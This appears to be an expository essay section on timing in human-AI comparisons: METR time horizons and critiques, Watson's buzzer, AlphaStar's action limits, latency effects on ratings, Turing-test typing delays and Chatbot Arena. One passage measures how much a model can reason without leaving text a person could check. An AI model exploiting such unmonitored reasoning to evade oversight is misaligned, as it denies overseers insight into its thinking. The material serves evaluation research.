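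To check its main results, METR multiplied each task's length by a random factor drawn from the variation in human times. The forecast changed little, but random errors tend to cancel out over many tasks, so this check can't detect an error that grows with task length. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people shifted the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. But ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks, which would also produce an error that grows with length. If it did, the long tasks would take a typical professional longer than recorded, and the time horizons would really be growing faster than estimated.

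METR also tested whether its simple harnesses were limiting models' performance by comparing them with commercial ones, Claude Code for Opus 4.5 and Codex for GPT-5. It found no significant difference in either model's time horizon. This may be because METR gives agents generous budgets, since Codex's advantage on Terminal-Bench disappeared when agents had more time.

### How well human time predicts difficulty for AI

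Even an accurate human time can be a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that people can quickly solve some spatial puzzles that are hard for AI, and that AI can quickly do some tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test whether tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. They estimated each task's difficulty from which systems solved it, then fitted a curve relating difficulty to human working time. Overall, longer tasks were harder. But the curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a system that can do 3-minute tasks needs only a small improvement to do 30-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, takes a much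 larger improvement.

METR assumed a straight line in its original curves, and Nguyen and Fithian's version predicted held-out results better. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the systems' estimated abilities without converting them into human time. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's original horizons, so METR's chart may be a good record of relative ability even where its minutes and hours are misleading.

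Another problem is that tasks of equal length vary in difficulty. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a critique by an outside statistician, argues that METR's horizons describe a task of typical difficulty for its length, and that allowing for unusually hard tasks makes the 80% horizons about ten times shorter. The critique estimates that this would change forecasts by no more than about a year, because it lowers the horizons without changing their trend.

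Real work may differ from METR's tasks more than those tasks differ from one another. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with a changing environment, than on other tasks of the same length. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At 80% success, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google.

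Naam inferred these estimates from the models' scores on another index of AI capability, not from METR measurements. Part of the gap could also come from how well the people being timed know the code. If OpenAI's times are for researchers who know it, METR's contractors might need 5 to 18 times as long for the same work, which would account for much of a 33-fold difference.

The 16-minute horizon also depends on the choice of 80% success as the threshold. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. If that figure and the 16 minutes describe similar tasks, a logistic curve through both gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 10 minutes, which is much longer because the agents can often do long tasks but also fail at many short ones.

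A constant 33-fold gap would matter less than it seems, because at one doubling every 3.6 months it equals 18 months of progress. Naam's more serious claim is that the internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short period for measuring a trend, but if the slower growth continues, METR's growth rate won't apply to this kind of work.

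Some work has no clear human completion time because people disagree about when it is finished. METR's November update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the results useful.

Timing people also takes a lot of work. The 2025 paper used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting human times from how well models perform, so that new benchmarks don't each need a study of people. This would save work, but it could hide the mismatches that critics worry about. If a puzzle takes people one minute and most models fail it, a prediction based on the models would probably make it look like a long task.

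### Horizons without written reasoning

Researchers can apply the same method to a model that has to answer immediately, without writing any reasoning. This measures how much the model can work out without leaving text that a person could check. In December 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes on mathematics problems under this restriction, and that such horizons were doubling about every nine months. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours on METR's software tasks, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks are so different. Greenblatt also had no human timings, so he asked Opus 4.5 to estimate how long a typical entrant in a selective American school competition would need.

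Reasoning tokens offer a measure of difficulty that doesn't require guessing human times. A researcher could let a model reason in writing, count the tokens it uses on each problem, and find the count at which it gets half the answers right without written reasoning. That count is the model's horizon. If a model with a horizon of 800 tokens used 2.44 times as many tokens on every problem, its horizon would be 1,952 tokens with the same ability. Using one reference model's token counts to rate the problems for all the others would avoid this, though the ratings would still reflect which problems are hard for that model.

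### Watson's buzzer

METR ignores the machine's speed, but speed can decide the winner of a direct contest. In February 2011, IBM's question-answering system Watson played the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* against two of its greatest champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600.

Contestants on the show may not buzz until the host has finished reading the clue and a light comes on. Anyone who buzzes early is locked out for a quarter of a second. Watson received the clue as text and an electronic signal when the light came on, and could press its button within about 10 milliseconds. The show's producers had insisted that it press a real button with a mechanical thumb, which slowed it slightly. People need around 200 milliseconds to react to a signal they are waiting for, about as long as Donders took to repeat a vowel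 known in advance.

IBM's team replied that good players anticipate the light by listening to the host's voice, so they can sometimes beat any machine that only reacts. This is true, but a person has to time every press almost perfectly, while Watson was fast whenever it was confident enough to buzz. Jennings wrote afterwards that most contestants know most of the answers, and that the buzzer usually decides who wins.

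Buzzer speed can greatly affect how many clues a player answers. Suppose two players each know 80% of the answers, independently of each other, and one always wins the buzzer when both know. The faster player answers 80% of the clues, and the slower one answers only the 16% that they alone know. Even if the slower player knew 90% of the answers and the faster one 70%, the faster player would still answer more clues, 70% to 27%.

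Watson still had to understand the clues and judge whether its answers were right, which was a major achievement in 2011. But the scores exaggerate its advantage in knowledge. The final round of each game has no buzzer, and every player has 30 seconds to write an answer. Over the two games, Jennings and Rutter each got both of these questions right. Watson got one right and answered "Toronto" to the other, which was in the category US cities. Two questions are far too few to rank the players, but a whole match in this format would have been a better test of knowledge.

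### AlphaStar's action limits

In January 2019, DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professional StarCraft II players, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. Players of this strategy game gather resources and command armies in real time, and commentators measure their speed in actions per minute. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than either professional, and argued that it had won through better decisions.

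Critics objected that the average obscured short bursts of more than 1,000 actions per minute during battles, when speed matters most. Human totals also include many redundant clicks, whereas nearly all of AlphaStar's actions had a purpose and landed exactly where intended. DeepMind had set limits, including a maximum of 600 actions per minute over any five seconds. But that limit allowed 50 actions in five seconds, so a program could take 25 of them in one second, a rate of 1,500 per minute.

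AlphaStar could also see every visible part of the map at once, while people have to move a camera. DeepMind trained a version that used a camera, and MaNa beat it in a live match. One game can't show how much the camera mattered, particularly since this version had trained for less time.

For its paper in *Nature* that October, DeepMind had AlphaStar use the in-game camera and tightened the limit to 22 actions in any five seconds, with TLO's approval. One action could combine selecting a unit, giving an order and choosing a target, so the game's own counter might count it as three. Under these rules, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official server. This ranking was better evidence of strategic skill than the January matches, though AlphaStar's precise clicking could still have helped.

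### What a fair comparison should hold equal

To compare knowledge or planning, the organisers should give both sides the same information at the same time, and either remove the advantage of fast reactions or delay the machine's reactions by a realistic amount. Limits on the machine's actions should reflect how precisely people can act and how fast they can act in short bursts, as well as their average speed. Both sides also need comparable tools, practice and background knowledge of the task.

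Comparisons between people and AI agents should also treat failures the same way for both. METR scores an agent on all its attempts but calculates human times only from successful human attempts. Contractors succeeded in 51% of their attempts at the longer tasks, so an agent that completes half of those tasks has about the same success rate as the people who set the times. Reporting that the agent succeeds only half the time, without giving the human figure, makes it look less capable than those people.

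An employer deciding whether a person or a machine should do a job should consider the machine's speed along with its errors and cost. Making Watson buzz in more slowly would make Jeopardy! a fairer test of knowledge, but a company that needs thousands of questions answered every hour has no reason to slow the machine down.

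## How delay changes people's ratings of AI systems

People rating an AI system's answers may take a long delay as a sign that the system is thinking hard, struggling or broken, and any of these impressions can change the score. This problem is separate from raters' own decision times, because the delay comes before they have anything to judge.

### An experiment with three delays

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of waiting on 240 American adults who regularly used AI assistants. Each person did three tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and the rest did advice tasks, such as improving an email to a friend who wanted to become an artist.

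The time to first token was 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and each participant had the same delay throughout. The text then appeared at 25 tokens per second in every group, so a 300-token answer took 14, 21 or 32 seconds. The server began generating immediately and held the text back until the delay was over, so a longer wait involved no extra computation. While waiting, participants saw only a pulsing cursor, with no label such as "thinking".

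After all three tasks, participants rated the answers on seven scales from 1 to 7. The table shows the ratings for thoughtfulness:

| Time to first token | People | Noticed a delay | Thoughtfulness | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 79 | 26.6% | 5.76 | 1.18 |
| 9 seconds | 80 | 66.3% | 6.09 | 0.90 |
| 20 seconds | 81 | 81.5% | 6.11 | 0.82 |

People rated the 2-second answers as significantly less thoughtful than the others. They also rated them as less useful than the 9-second answers, at 6.19 against 6.44. The paper's abstract implies that people also found the 20-second answers more useful than the 2-second ones, but that difference was not significant. Delay had no significant effect on ratings of trust, clarity, relevance, apparent understanding of the task or whether the answers met expectations. It also didn't change how many prompts people sent.

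Tan and colleagues asked the 140 people who had noticed a delay how it affected them. Of these, 63 said it made little or no difference, and 43 thought the AI was thinking or processing. Others suspected a technical problem, especially after 20-second waits. One wondered whether their internet connection had failed.

The effects are small. Thoughtfulness ratings differed by about 0.3 standard deviations between the 2-second and 9-second groups. If the ratings were normally distributed, a random person from the 9-second group would give a higher rating than one from the 2-second group about 59% of the time. With a simple correction for testing seven ratings, a result would need a p-value below 0.0071 to be significant. The result for thoughtfulness (p = 0.007) just meets this threshold, but the one for usefulness (p = 0.028) does not.

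The exclusions are another reason for caution. Of 303 otherwise eligible people, Tan and colleagues removed 63 because their median delay was more than 20% longer than intended. This rule allowed an extra 0.4 seconds in the 2-second group and 4 seconds in the 20-second group, so a slow connection was more likely to disqualify someone from the 2-second group. The final groups were almost equal in size but may have contained different kinds of people.

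Because people gave ratings only once, at the end, the experiment can't show whether their impression came from the first answer or built up over the session. Nobody experienced two different delays, so the experiment also can't show how people would compare a fast system with a slow one.

People in the experiment found slower answers more thoughtful, but they did not trust them more or think that the model understood the task better. Felicia Tan went further than these results support when she told Washington Square News (2026), New York University's student newspaper, that a designer who wanted a model to seem more powerful than it was "could just make it slow".

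### Why other studies disagree

Very short delays may not matter. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), Lee, Srivastava and colleagues had people use four language models for tasks such as solving crosswords, and found no significant preference for the faster ones. But the average delays ranged only from 0.12 to 0.48 seconds, and the researchers had excluded some models for being too slow. One of those was 50 times slower than a model that took 0.36 seconds, which would mean an 18-second wait.

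The models also differed in quality. Two had the same 0.12-second delay, yet people's willingness to chat with them again averaged 4.09 out of 5 for one and 3.35 for the other. Differences this large could hide a small effect of speed.

Longer delays can also lower ratings. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, asked people to imagine getting sales forecasts from either a colleague or an algorithm. In one experiment, 486 people rated the accuracy of the forecasts from 1 to 7:

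| Source of forecast | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

Participants read descriptions of how quickly these forecasts arrived, such as "immediately" or "after a long pause", instead of experiencing the delays themselves. The question about accuracy mentioned the delay again, which may have exaggerated its effect. However, a later experiment without that reminder also found lower ratings for a slow algorithm. In that experiment, 236 people each rated 12 football predictions that were described as either all fast or all slow. The fast algorithm's advantage grew from 0.44 points on the first prediction to 0.78 on the last.

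Expectations about difficulty explain part of the contrast between colleague and algorithm. About 80% of participants thought that forecasting sales was difficult for a person, and a similar share thought it was easy for an algorithm. A long pause may suggest diligence on a hard task and trouble on an easy one. When Efendić and colleagues told people that predictions were difficult, they rated slow ones as more accurate than fast ones. But difficulty can't explain the whole contrast, because slowness still improved the ratings of human predictions and not those of algorithmic ones.

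Tan and colleagues' participants may have thought writing and giving advice were harder for a machine than forecasting. People may also have come to expect chatbots to take time to reason, which was not yet a familiar idea in 2020. Neither study tested these explanations.

*Investigating the Effects of Response Times in Human-AI Communication on User Perception* (Lavnikevich, 2026), a master's thesis, tested the role of difficulty more directly. Participants read or heard prepared answers to simple and complex questions after 0.4 or 6 seconds and said whether they believed them. Lavnikevich predicted that people would believe quick answers to simple questions and slow answers to complex ones. The averages followed this pattern in a text chat, but with a synthetic voice, people tended to believe quick answers more overall. The predicted pattern was not statistically significant in either experiment.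 The experiments had only 36 and 34 participants, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one on thoughtfulness.

Long waits seem to do more harm in spoken conversation. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti et al., 2025), 54 people talked to nine characters in virtual reality, which replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. When the characters gave no sign of thinking during the wait, people rated them as less competent after 6.5 seconds than after 1.5. Asked to name a favourite, 31 people chose a character that had replied after 1.5 seconds, compared with the 18 expected by chance. Gestures and phrases such as "Hmm, let's see" made the longer delays seem shorter but didn't significantly improve ratings of competence.

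The length of the wait alone can't explain these results, since 6.5 seconds lowered ratings in one study and 9 seconds raised them in another. People usually reply within a second in spoken conversation, so a long silence is more noticeable there than in a text chat. The wording of the ratings may also matter. Maslych and colleagues asked whether each character was "reliable, competent, and interactive", and a slow character is less interactive almost by definition, while "thoughtful" suggests taking time. A delay could therefore raise one rating and lower the other without changing whether people thought the answers were right.

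A delay might even make ratings more accurate. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) suggest that a slower response may be better when an algorithm helps with an important decision, such as whether to grant parole. Tan and colleagues cite this work as evidence both that people consider slow advice more accurate and that waiting helps them tell good advice from bad. These effects are different, because ratings of wrong answers should rise if people simply think more highly of slow answers, but fall if they use the wait to think for themselves.

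Researchers can distinguish the two only if they know which answers are wrong. Participants in Lavnikevich's experiments believed about two-thirds of the answers, although they knew that half were wrong. Believing more answers after a delay would therefore not necessarily have been an improvement.

### Typing delays in Turing tests

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A machine that writes a paragraph in one second is easy to identify, so developers often slow it down. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) describes a delay with four parts, which add up to roughly:

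delay in seconds = 1 + 0.3 × characters in the reply + 0.03 × characters in the previous message + random thinking time

The terms that depend on length simulate the time spent typing and reading. A 60-character reply to a 100-character message would take 1 + 18 + 3 = 22 seconds, plus the thinking time.

*Who are you?* (2026) used a similar method in a game where Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro imitated a particular person, using that person's autobiography and old messages. The system waited ten seconds or until the model had finished generating, whichever was later, and added a small random delay. It then displayed the reply at 40 words per minute. Replies took about 25 seconds on average, including about 11 seconds for the model to generate the text. A constant typing speed could itself reveal that the player was a machine, because people pause and correct themselves.

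Adding delays is reasonable if the claim is that a machine can converse like a person, because the delays stop judges from relying on speed, which is irrelevant to that claim. But the system that passes includes the software that imitates typing, so a pass would not show that people would mistake the same model for a human if it replied at its normal speed.

Delays also reduce how much evidence a judge can collect in a fixed time. Suppose a conversation lasts five minutes and the judge takes 20 seconds to read each reply and write the next message. There is time for seven exchanges if the machine takes 22 seconds to reply, and for 13 if it takes 2 seconds. A slower machine may pass partly because the judge asks it fewer questions. Researchers could avoid this by fixing the number of exchanges instead of the length of the conversation. They could also deliver every message from the person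 and the machine after the same interval, which would hide speed without imitating typing.

The rules of a Turing test can greatly affect its result. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) argue that studies reporting a pass had not followed Turing's instructions precisely. They ran his three-player game with GPT-4, adding scientific standards where Turing had left out details. Only one participant mistook the model for the human, and the researchers concluded that claims of a pass were premature. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* reached the opposite conclusion, but it tested different models, including GPT-4.5, so we cannot tell from the disagreement how much typing delays affect the result.

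### Speed in side-by-side comparisons

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the one they prefer. The votes determine the models' leaderboard rankings. The site hides the models' names until after the vote, which helps keep their reputations from influencing the result.

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) showed 162 people a web page that described a model either accurately, as a better model, or as a worse one, and then had them use it. Before using it, people rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average if the page had oversold it and 4.79 if the page had undersold it. After three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed, even though the description had no significant effect on the quality of people's work. Morabito and colleagues recommend that evaluators either hide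 a model's identity or measure what people expect of it.

Even when a model's name is hidden, a regular voter may recognise it by the wait if they know that one company's model usually reasons for a minute before answering.

The effect of speed on a vote depends on how a site displays the answers. If each answer appears as the model generates it, voters can see which model is faster and start reading its answer first. The difference in speed may be more noticeable than in Tan and colleagues' experiment, where each person experienced only one delay.

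A site can instead wait until both answers are complete and show them together. Voters then can't tell which model was faster, but they have to wait for the slower one. Impatient people may leave without voting, so patient people would be overrepresented in the results.

Even a modest preference for one speed could affect a leaderboard. On the Elo scale, which many model leaderboards use, a model that wins 55% of its votes against another is about 35 points ahead. If speed alone caused that result, two equally good models would appear to differ by that much. A developer could also try to gain votes by changing a model's delay without improving its answers.

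A site could check whether delay affects votes by entering the same model twice, with a short delay for one copy and a long delay for the other. If speed doesn't matter, each copy should win about half of the votes between them. About 780 votes would give an 80% chance of detecting a 55–45 split. The site would have to repeat the check for different kinds of prompt, since voters may want a quick answer to a factual question but expect to wait for an essay.

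### Separating speed from quality

Evaluators can give all the models the same delay. Suppose people would rate two models as follows:

| | 2-second delay | 10-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Model B | 5.9 | 6.2 |

If model A normally takes 10 seconds to respond and model B takes 2, A will score 6.1 and B 5.9. If both take 2 seconds or both take 10, B will score 0.1 higher than A. Using equal delays shows which answers people prefer after a given wait, but evaluators can do this only by slowing the faster model. They also need to display the text at the same rate, because models differ in both when they start writing and how fast they write.

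Evaluators can hide delays by generating answers in advance and showing only the finished text. This is the simplest way to find out which answers are better, and it suits expert grading of essays or medical advice. It works less well for conversations, where each prompt depends on the previous answer.

Someone choosing a service also needs to know how people react to its normal speed. Evaluators can ask people to use the live system and rate the text and the wait separately, but the wait can still influence their ratings of the text. Tan and colleagues asked how thoughtful the responses were, not how fast, and the delay still affected the ratings. One solution is to have a second group rate the same answers without waiting for them. Any difference between the two groups' ratings of the text shows how much using the live system, including the wait, changed the live users' opinion of it.
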